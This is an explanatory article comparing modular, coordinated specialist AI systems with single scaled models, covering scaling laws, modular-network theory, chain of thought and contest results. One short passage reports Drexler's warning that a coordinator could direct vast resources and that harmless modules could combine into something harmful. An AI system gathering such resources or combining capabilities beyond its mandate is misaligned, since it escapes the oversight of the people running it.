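# The AI modularity hypothesis: coordinated specialist systems versus one scaled-up model

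## What the hypothesis claims, and what counts as a module

The AI modularity hypothesis is that many specialist AI systems, joined by shared interfaces and coordinated by general language models, can match or beat one ever-larger model, and that the combined system will also be sturdier, easier to understand and easier to alter. The alternative is a monolithic model, a single network trained as a whole on every task, with no parts assigned in advance to particular functions. The hypothesis makes four claims, and any of them could be true even if the others are false.

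1. For the same amount of computation, a modular system performs better than a monolithic model.
2. A modular system is more robust, because a fault in one part stays there or another part catches it.
3. People can more easily work out how a modular system reached its output.
4. People can more easily change a modular system, by adding or replacing one part without retraining the rest.

A hospital might sensibly choose a modular system over a slightly more accurate monolithic one, because its engineers can replace the part that reads X-rays when a new scanner arrives. A modular system could also top every benchmark and still be fragile, if all its answers pass through one unreliable coordinator (the component that decides which modules act, in what order, and how to combine their outputs).

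### What makes a part a module

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity. Some fields stress that modules interact little, others that they specialise, and others that people can reuse or replace them. Two older ideas, from Herbert Simon and David Parnas, make modularity precise enough to test.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, though not negligibly, between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room nearly even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at about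 one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Simon wrote the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix, with the large entries in blocks along the diagonal and every entry outside the blocks below some small number ε. The smaller ε is, the fewer systems qualify. Most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so Simon had to loosen his definition to include it. The coordinator of a modular AI system raises much the same problem, because it has strong links to nearly all the specialists.

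Simon's best-known argument for this kind of structure is a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so he loses very little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon warned against taking this number seriously when applied to evolution. The more important limit for AI is that the finished watches are equally good, so the parable suggests that modular systems are easier to build and repair, but not that they perform better once built.

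In his 1972 paper *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the software engineer Parnas argued for information hiding, the principle that each module should hide a design decision, preferably one likely to change, behind an interface that stays the same. For example, a library's software might have a module with one command, `find(title)`, which searches an alphabetical list and returns a shelf number. If a programmer later replaces the list with a database, the lending program needs no change because it only calls `find(title)`. If the lending program had read the list directly, the replacement would have broken it.

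We can combine these ideas to define a module as a part of an AI system that has its own function and affects the rest of the system mainly through a defined interface. An interface is the agreed form in which modules exchange information, which can be text, structured data, code or internal vectors. A part can meet Simon's criterion without meeting Parnas's. For example, two neural networks may interact only through a short list of numbers, but retraining one can change what the numbers represent, and then the other stops working.

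Some definitions are much wider. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a model as modular if it can be written as $f(x) = g(r(x))$, where $r$ selects the modules that act on an input $x$ and $g$ combines their outputs. The survey includes modules that designers build, modules that emerge during training, and "implicit" modules, which include the layers and even the single units of any deep network. If layers count, every monolithic model is already modular, so the hypothesis makes a substantive claim only if modules must have a boundary that the monolithic model lacks.

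Sun and Guyon distinguish dividing a task from dividing a system. One can split a problem into steps and still give every step to the same network. For example, a language model that writes itself a plan and then follows it divides the task without adding any modules.

### Three levels of modularity

At the smallest scale, the modules are blocks inside one network. A common example is a mixture of experts, in which a learned router saves computation by activating only some blocks of weights for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The blocks are usually trained together and exchange information through internal vectors that nobody designed, so an engineer can't necessarily remove one on its own.

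One level up, the modules are whole models that are trained separately and then combined. A developer might train one model on chemistry and another on computer code, then merge their weights or add a router that sends each question to one of them. Each module works on its own before it is combined with the others, and different teams can own different modules.

The widest level includes models, tools and ordinary programs. Biomni, a biomedical research system from a group at Stanford, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Much of what such parts exchange is text, code or structured data that a person can read. Many of the parts use no machine learning.

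Evidence about one of these levels doesn't necessarily apply to another. Mixture of experts can reduce the compute needed for training, but that isn't evidence that a team can quickly replace one expert block. Similarly, being able to replace a database easily in a system like Biomni isn't evidence about what happens inside its language model.

### The case for one large model

The main evidence on the other side is a set of regularities known as scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. When neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

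$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. The corresponding exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute spent in the best way, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Those are modest returns, but they were predictable, and the trends showed no sign of bending over more than six orders of magnitude.

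Other results in the same paper bear more directly on modularity. When Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. As loss on the training distribution fell, loss on books and Wikipedia, which differed from the training text, also fell, and the gap stayed roughly constant. Size seemed to matter far more than structure, and improvement carried over to other material without a specialist for each kind. But the study varied the proportions of undivided networks and did not compare one network with several separate ones.

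Kaplan's team had advised using most additional compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. More careful statements of the scaling law also include a floor below which loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes give different slopes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats the laws mainly as a guide to dividing compute between model size and data. They have no term for dividing a model into parts, so they set a strong baseline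 for the modularity hypothesis but don't show whether anything can beat it.

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton sees one pattern repeating over 70 years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a domain into a system, which helps at first and pleases them. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had encoded human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. Statistical speech recognition overtook systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision. Sutton expects two general methods,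 search and learning, to keep improving with computation.

The warning applies to modules because a designer who decides that a system needs planning, memory and cardiology modules has built in a human theory of how knowledge divides. This is a serious objection to boundaries drawn by hand, but a much weaker one to boundaries that a system learns for itself, or to specialists that learn everything inside their boundaries through training.

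Sutton's bitter lesson also concerns general methods, which are not the same as general models. AlphaZero, one of the examples in the news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), was a single learning algorithm that beat specialised programs at several board games, but what it learned about chess did not automatically transfer to another game. Someone can therefore accept the bitter lesson completely and still use a general method to train many specialist models.

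### Who holds which view

Eric Drexler has argued for coordinated specialists the longest. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposed picturing it as a growing range of task-performing services that research and development produces. In a workshop talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions.

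*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) updates the position and touches on all four claims. Drexler argues that specialist models deliver more capacity for the money, that diverse models can check one another, that defined interfaces make capabilities visible, and that developers can update each specialist independently. In his account, large models still serve as coordinators, and generality becomes one specialty among others. He also warns that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, and that harmless modules could combine into something harmful.

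His capability argument is based on how training compute scales. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the best number of tokens rises with the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. The compute needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion each, with ten times as many parameters in total.

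The calculation is right, but it leaves out the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the single model needs 10 trillion tokens, while the hundred smaller ones need 1 trillion each, or 100 trillion in total. If they are all trained on the same general text, they will learn much the same things and the extra capacity will largely be wasted. If each is trained only on its own field, it needs a trillion tokens from that field, which would be hard to find for a subject like cardiology. Each small model also gets a hundredth of the compute. On Kaplan's exponent, stretched well past the range of the original experiments, that means a loss about a quarter higher on general text, which the specialist has to make up for in its own domain. The usual solution is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data, but then the specialists depend on a large general model that someone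 has already paid to train.

Drexler concedes that expertise and coordination have been expensive, and expects AI assistance to make both cheaper. His evidence that industry has already changed course is weaker, because much of it is in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude wrote from an automated research report, and he tells readers not to cite the details as facts.

Salatiello starts from the brain, which is modular at every scale from neurons to large cortical networks and learns with far fewer resources. By his figures, training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt hours, while running a human brain for 18 years takes 3.15. The comparison is a little unfair, since copies of one trained model can serve millions of people. Brains may also be modular because of constraints that computers only partly share. In some simulations he reviews, penalising connections was enough to produce modular networks.

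His other argument is the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Salatiello infers that AI needs problem-specific modules instead of a universal architecture. This inference is hasty, because the average includes many problems with no structure, whereas the problems people care about may have enough in common for one set of built-in assumptions to suit them all. The theorem also applies to a modular system, since the system as a whole is a single learning method.

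The survey is more persuasive where it reports experiments, including unfavourable ones. Modular networks generalised well to new combinations of familiar rules when designers knew the task's structure and assigned modules to match. In more realistic settings, where nobody knew the structure, the modules often failed to specialise and brought no consistent gain. Salatiello argues against scaling mostly by citing rising costs and the exhaustion of public data. These are reasons to look for an alternative, but they do not show that modularity works.

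Others expect general models to absorb what specialists can do. Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling would stop working soon, and reported that most leading researchers expect more compute and data to keep improving frontier models. The startup Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, had publicised a strong, light, flexible sheet whose design resembled a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they weren't experts. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why advocates of modules have to consider that a specialist's lead may last only until the next general model is released.

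A person can doubt that scaling is enough without favoring modularity. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not reach human-level AI, and his proposed architecture has six distinct modules. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, is pursuing systems that learn from experience without human data. This approach changes how a model learns but implies nothing about how many parts it has.

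### What a fair test holds equal

Testing the capability claim requires matched compute, meaning that both systems may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or money. Hoffmann and colleagues provide a good example of such a test, though both of their models were monolithic. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same compute budget as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

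A fair test has to compare the modular system with a single model that is good for its budget. If somebody had built a modular system in 2021 that beat Gopher at equal cost, the result would have seemed to favor modules, even though a better-trained monolithic model could have done the same.

A comparison also has to specify which resource it measures. Training takes about $6ND$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, while running the finished model takes about $2N$ operations per token. Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla takes about a quarter as much to run. A modular system can easily take more compute to run than a single model, even when each specialist uses little, if its coordinator calls them twenty times per question. If the specialists began as copies of a general model, or learned from its answers, a comparison of total training compute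 has to include that model as well. Both systems should have the same access to data and tools, and human effort has to be counted too. If a team spends six months adjusting the boundaries between modules and an afternoon on the single model's instructions, any advantage for the modular system could come from the extra work rather than the design.

Comparisons of robustness, interpretability and ease of change should use two systems that have equal compute and perform about equally well. A weak system may be easy to understand simply because it does little.

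General models that call tools are now common, and they are the hardest systems to count for or against the hypothesis. Salatiello classifies them as clearly modular, and Drexler presents Biomni as an example of what he predicted. An advocate of scale can reply that one monolithic model in Biomni chooses the tools, writes the requests and interprets the results. Both descriptions are accurate, because the system as a whole is modular and a general model coordinates it. Researchers can at least test how much each part contributes by removing the specialised tools and keeping the language model, or by keeping the tools and substituting a weaker or stronger model. If a stronger model with only a web browser and a code interpreter does as well as the original with all 150 tools, the specialised modules were making up for a weakness that scale has since removed.

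## Why splitting a problem can reduce the data needed to learn it

The theoretical case for modules is mostly about data. Suppose a carmaker lets customers choose six options, such as the engine and the paint, with ten choices for each, and a learner has to predict the price of any order. There are $10^6$, or one million, possible orders. But if the price is the sum of six option prices, there are only 6 × 10 = 60 prices to learn. A learner that uses this fact can work out the price of every order from the prices of as few as 55 well-chosen orders. (It doesn't need 60, because adding 100 euros to every engine and taking 100 euros off every paint leaves the totals unchanged.) In general, a task with $k$ independent parts and $n$ values for each has $n^k$ combinations but only $k \times n$ values to learn.

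The saving shrinks if the parts interact. If the carmaker gives discounts for pairs of options, the learner needs a 100-entry table for each of the 15 pairs, or 1,500 entries in total. If every price depends on all six choices at once, the learner needs the full million. The learner also has to know or discover how the problem divides into parts.

### The theorem for modular networks

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) makes a similar argument for continuous inputs. It describes a task by its intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of input quantities that can vary independently. If ten evenly spaced examples are enough to cover the range of one quantity, covering two at the same spacing takes a grid of 100 examples, and covering $m$ takes $10^m$. A network that has to learn an arbitrary function of the whole input therefore needs exponentially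 more data as $m$ rises.

To calculate the error, they use a simplified model that treats a network as linear in its weights. The correct output is a weighted sum of infinitely many features of the input, and the network can adjust the weights on only the first $p$ of them. The share of the variation in the target that lies beyond the network's reach is

$$(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}$$

where $\Omega$ is a constant greater than 1. As $m$ rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 1. Boopathy and colleagues found that $\Omega = 1.57$ fitted their experiments best. With that value and 1,000 adjustable weights, the network misses about 6 percent of the variation when $m$ is 2 and about 89 percent when $m$ is 9. The exponential growth in complexity is an assumption here, which they took from earlier work on regression. Their first theorem works out the error that follows from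 it.

Their modular network has the form

$$f(x) = \frac{f_1(U_1 x) + f_2(U_2 x) + \dots + f_K(U_K x)}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Each of the $K$ modules $f_j$ is an ordinary network. The matrix $U_j$ reduces the $m$-dimensional input to $b$ numbers before the module receives it, and the system sums the modules' outputs. The second theorem assumes that the target has the same form. Each module then only has to learn a function of $b$ quantities, so $b$ replaces $m$ in the exponent. If $b$ is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the missed share is about 1 percent, however large $m$ is.

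The data a modular network needs grows roughly in proportion to $m$, because each module has to learn which direction in the input matters to it, and it takes $m$ numbers to specify a direction. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the data needed is independent of $m$, which is slightly too strong. Their proof assumes that the model has more than $mb$ parameters, and the independence holds only when the training data outnumber the parameters. Linear growth is still an enormous saving over exponential growth, and it is the same kind of saving as in the carmaker example.

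The theorem depends on $b$ staying small as the task grows. If a cardiology module needs a patient's whole record to interpret one scan, it receives nearly the full input, and splitting the problem saves little data. Boopathy and colleagues expect a similar benefit from routers, but only to the extent that they give each module a low-dimensional input. A router that forwards an entire question to one specialist doesn't reduce the input's dimension, although it may narrow the range of questions the specialist has to handle.

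### Experiments on tasks with known parts

In the first experiment, the target was a sum of several functions, each made of sine waves and depending on a single number computed from the input. The monolithic network needed less data than a modular network trained in the ordinary way, even though the task was designed to be modular.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training to find which part of the input each module should receive. For any candidate projection $U_j$, they calculated how large the weights needed to be to fit the training data through it. A wrong projection mixes the parts, which tends to require larger weights, so they adjusted the projections to make the weights small. When training started from these projections, the modular network needed less data than either of the others.

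They also tried a nonlinear version of the sine-wave task, with 1,000 training examples, and a task based on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each input in the CIFAR-10 task joined six photographs, and the network had to classify all six. The test used combinations of classes that never appeared in training.

| Network | Test loss on nonlinear sine waves (lower is better) | Accuracy on unseen combinations of six images |
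|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 | 42.56% |
| Modular, ordinary training | 0.555 | 45.26% |
| Modular, with the added step | 0.393 | 49.90% |

On the sine waves, the difference between the two modular networks is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, but both clearly beat the monolithic one. On the photographs the uncertainty is tiny, but the modular networks had other advantages. All their modules shared the same weights, because recognising a cat is the same job in every position, and the monolithic network was not built to use this fact. Each of the 32 modules also had a first layer as wide as the monolithic network's, so the experiment held data equal but not compute. In a separate test with heavy noise in the training images, the added step no longer helped, though both modular networks stayed about three points ahead of the monolithic one.

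The data requirement still grew with dimension in practice. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

### Whether training finds the right modules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied this difficulty using artificial tasks for which they knew the right division. Each example came with a label for the rule that applied to it. For example, the input (1, 2) might require the output 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. They trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

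- A monolithic network received the input and the rule label.
- In a standard modular network, each module gave an answer and a confidence score, and the network weighted the answers by confidence.
- In a rule-routed network, the weighting depended only on the rule label, but the network still had to learn which module should handle which rule.
- In a ground-truth network, the experimenters assigned each rule to its own module.

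The ground-truth network did best in 61.4 percent of the experiments, the rule-routed network in 20.5 percent, the monolithic network in 10.8 percent and the standard modular network in 7.3 percent. In a direct comparison, the standard modular network beat the monolithic one 59.6 percent of the time, usually by a small margin. When there were only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the standard modular one and sometimes better.

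Given enough capacity, a monolithic network can represent any function that the ground-truth network can, so the ground-truth network's advantage must come from the solutions reached in training. Mittal and colleagues found that training went wrong in two ways. One was collapse, where some modules go unused and others take on several rules. In one network with four rules, the third module never became active and the fourth handled two rules. The other was poor specialisation, where several modules contribute to the same rule. Both problems got worse as the number of rules increased, and perfect specialisation also helped most when there were many rules.

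Collapse may come from a feedback loop, in which a module that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more examples and so improves faster. One remedy Mittal and colleagues suggest is load balancing, which pushes a network to use its modules more evenly. However, using modules evenly doesn't guarantee that they specialise, since a network that picks modules at random also uses them evenly.

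In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) stacked tiny modules of 94 weights each and trained them together. With five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to solve the task within the limit of a billion gradient computations.

These were all small networks, so the results are weak evidence of how often large models have the same faults. Mittal and colleagues also used fresh data at every training step, so they did not test whether specialised modules need less data. Their work does suggest that the theoretical reduction in data is easiest to achieve when someone already knows where to divide the problem. Engineers often know this when they connect a language model to a database, but rarely when they divide up general knowledge.

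### Getting the same saving inside one model

A single model can also divide a task by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, so a supporter of monolithic models can accept the theory and still favor one model. This method, called chain of thought, can make an otherwise infeasible learning problem manageable.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) demonstrates this with a problem called parity. The input is a string of $d$ bits, half of which are relevant. The learner has to say whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd or even, without being told which bits those are. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of relevant bits. A guess that gets 15 of the 16 positions right still predicts no better than chance, so the learner gets almost no sign that it is close.

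The intermediate steps break this problem into easy ones, each of which combines only two earlier values. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first pair has an odd number of ones and the second has an even number. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so the total is odd.

Wies and colleagues proved that if the training data include these intermediate results, a simple recurrent network (one that reads a sequence token by token) can learn parity in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with $d$. Without them, the number grows exponentially for standard gradient descent, though other researchers have avoided this with specially chosen initial weights. Mistakes accumulate slowly, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. The 32-bit problem has 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1 percent per step gives at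 most 1.5 percent overall.

The theorem extends to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such a problem can be written as a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes a small, fixed number of earlier results as input. Each gate's output can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from the final answers alone. The small number of inputs per gate corresponds to the small $b$ in the theorem for modular networks.

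Wies and colleagues also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned 32-bit parity easily when trained with intermediate labels, but failed to learn it in more than two million training steps without them.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, calculated how much data the written steps save. Their model applies the same function $T$ times, adding one token each time, and the last token is its answer. They measure the richness of the class of possible functions by its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the training data contain only questions and answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $T \times V$. If the data also include the whole chain, it grows only as $V \times \log T$. Leaving constants aside, a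 chain of 1,000 steps multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,000 without the written steps and by less than 10 with them.

This is because a visible chain turns each example into $T$ examples of the same function. When the chain is hidden and each token is a 0 or a 1, there can be up to $2^T$ chains between a question and its answer, and the learner has to allow for all of them. The formula uses the logarithms of these counts, which gives $\log T$ when the chain is visible and $T$ when it is hidden.

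For some simpler classes of function, learning requires little or no extra data when the chain is hidden. But hiding the chain can still make learning computationally intractable, again under standard cryptographic assumptions, even when each step only checks whether a weighted sum passes a threshold.

Joshi and colleagues also give an argument against separate specialists. The saving in data depends on using the same function at every step. If each step has its own function, the data needed grows in proportion to $T$ even when the whole chain is visible. A pipeline of separately trained specialists has this problem unless some of them share weights, as the modules did in the photograph experiment.

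These theorems therefore support decomposition in general, but they don't show that the parts should be separate models. Part of the remaining case for separate modules is that a small specialist might do one step with far less computation than a large model, which uses all its active weights for every token of a long chain. With either approach, someone or something must still supply the intermediate steps, as input-output examples for each specialist or as chains for a monolithic model to learn from.

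### Recombining familiar parts

A general model would be most useful if it could learn some combinations of parts and then handle the rest. If a task has $T$ steps and $D$ options for each step, there are $D^T$ possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on about $D \log D$ randomly chosen tasks can be enough to handle them all (with a small correction for $T$). A random sample of that size will probably include every option at every step.

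Their experiments with transformers agreed closely. For a parity problem with seven relevant bits out of 15, a transformer trained on about 122 tasks with written steps was more than 95 percent accurate on about 6,300 tasks it had not seen. On a smaller parity problem, transformers trained without written steps stayed only slightly above chance, however many tasks they trained on.

How well a model performs on new tasks can depend more on which tasks it trains on than on how many. In one test, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task in which bits 4 and 6 were both relevant, and the model still scored 96.2 percent on those tasks. In another, they removed every task with bit 5 in the second position. Accuracy on the missing tasks fell to 45.6 percent, which is about chance, even though training included tasks with bit 5 in other positions.

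Some networks can recombine parts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain networks on families of tasks, each task built by combining a few of $M$ possible parts. Larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on unseen combinations, and the number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can represent a broad class of such families with a number of neurons that grows linearly with $M$, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many.

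In one family of tasks with 16 parts, combined up to three at a time, plain networks explained at least 95 percent of the variation on unseen tasks. This weakens the argument that designers must build the parts into the architecture. Describing the task as a list of parts, in words or through worked examples made little difference, although some formats required a larger network. When a network succeeded, a linear readout of its internal activity could identify which parts the task contained. Transformers needed less data than the plain networks, so architecture still affected efficiency.

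The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues also found that success depended on the training tasks. The networks failed if a part never appeared, or if the parts fell into two groups and no task combined parts from both. In the second case, several rules fit the training data equally well, so no learner could tell which was right. A few very common parts did no harm, but the networks did noticeably worse when some parts were rare.

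Research on images also suggests that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately and found that the improvement came from more diverse combinations. Existing vision models such as CLIP did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of images, image generators trained on coloured shapes also benefited more from additional distinct combinations than from extra copies of the same ones.

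It is less clear how well large language models recombine parts, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what was in their training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer without intermediate steps may be artifacts of benchmark design. For example, a benchmark might treat "sort the list, then find its most common value" as a new combination, but sorting doesn't change the answer, so the model only needs to find the most common value, which it has already learned to do.

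Finding separate parts inside a network also does not prove that the network can recombine them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found consistent evidence that networks represent information in separable parts, but notes that many earlier studies found networks poor at handling new combinations. One explanation it offers is that a network may form separable representations only for combinations it has already been exposed to.

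Models' trouble with new combinations may come partly from how they are trained. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared training a model to imitate correct outputs with rewarding it for correct final results. Imitation tended to make models overfit the combinations common in training, while rewards improved performance on new ones, especially more complex ones. Both methods trained a single model, so better training may close some of the gap that advocates of modules hope to close by changing the architecture.

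Separate modules have the clearest advantage on the rare parts of a problem. If a hospital's general model was trained on too few cases of one heart condition, engineers could train a specialist model on cases of that condition alone, without collecting examples of it in combination with every other illness. This works only if the specialist can do its job without information about the other illnesses. If those illnesses change how the condition looks on a scan, the engineers need examples of the combinations too.

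## When a specialist beats a general model

A specialist model for one rare heart condition is worth having only if it does the job better or more cheaply than the general model the hospital could use instead. How the two compare depends partly on how developers build the specialist.

The most common way to build a specialist is to fine-tune a general model, which costs little compared with the original training. But the specialist inherits the general model's weaknesses and can lose some ability outside its domain. When a better general model comes out, the developers have to repeat the fine-tuning.

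Developers can also train a network from scratch using only data from the domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from protein sequences and from structures that laboratories had measured. Its designers could fit the whole network to that problem, but it lacks what a general model learns from text, so it can't read a biologist's question or explain its prediction.

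The remaining option is to write an exact program. The chess engine Stockfish has the rules of chess in its code, so it never makes an illegal move, and it searches millions of positions a second. Mathematicians write a statement and its proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker, which accepts the proof only if every step follows. Bugs aside, such programs are completely reliable at what they do. But someone has to be able to write down the rules, which nobody knows how to do for recognising a good essay, and the program accepts only input in its own format.

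### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist with the general models that came before and after it. The starting point was o1, a general model trained to use chain of thought. To make the specialist, o1-ioi, engineers continued o1's training with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. They also built a strategy by hand for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth 100 points each:

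1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. Run the candidates on test inputs that the model has made up, and group together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants have, starting with the hardest subtasks.

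o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the middle of the field. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy was worth nearly 60 points.

The later general model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI's researchers gave it each problem whole, generated about 1,000 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 had learned a version of the hand-built testing during training. It often wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one, and checked that their answers agreed.

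On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Fine-tuning raised it to 1,807, and the full hand-built strategy raised it to 2,214. Specialising therefore added 541 points, three-quarters of which came from the strategy. o3 then reached 2,724 without the fine-tuning or the strategy.

OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, so this comparison was not at matched compute. OpenAI also didn't report what a specialist built on o3 would have scored. The results do show that specialising helped a great deal within one generation of models, and that the next generation eliminated the lead within about half a year.

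After that, OpenAI stopped training contest specialists, at least for the IOI. It entered a group of general models in 2025, and only five of the 330 human participants did better, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. The Decoder also reported that at that year's world finals of the main university contest, the general model GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the other. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. It solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

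A team that starts with a weaker model can still gain by specialising. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's open models on solutions to contest problems. They then adapted the larger one for IOI 2026 and ran it during the contest, under the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

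The same work also contains evidence against specialising. On IOI 2025, where each model wrote a single solution at a time, the larger fine-tuned model scored 50.7 percent and GLM 5.2, a general open model, scored 66 percent. GLM 5.2 also scored higher on the two other contest benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the smaller NVIDIA model's IOI score by 25 points and the larger one's by only 5, although the larger model also received much less fine-tuning. Much of the winning system's strength came from submitting programs, reading the scores and trying again, which lifted the larger model from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. A general model could use that strategy too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar one to bring an open general model to gold-medal level with no fine-tuning.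 Ficek and colleagues' main comparison includes no closed frontier model, so it can't show whether their specialist beats the best generalists.

### Mathematical proof

In 2024 the leading systems for Olympiad mathematics were specialists. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both from Google DeepMind, together reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean by treating an unfinished proof as a position in a game, where each move is a command that changes what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is. On particularly hard problems, AlphaProof also trains the network further while it works, to adapt it to that problem.

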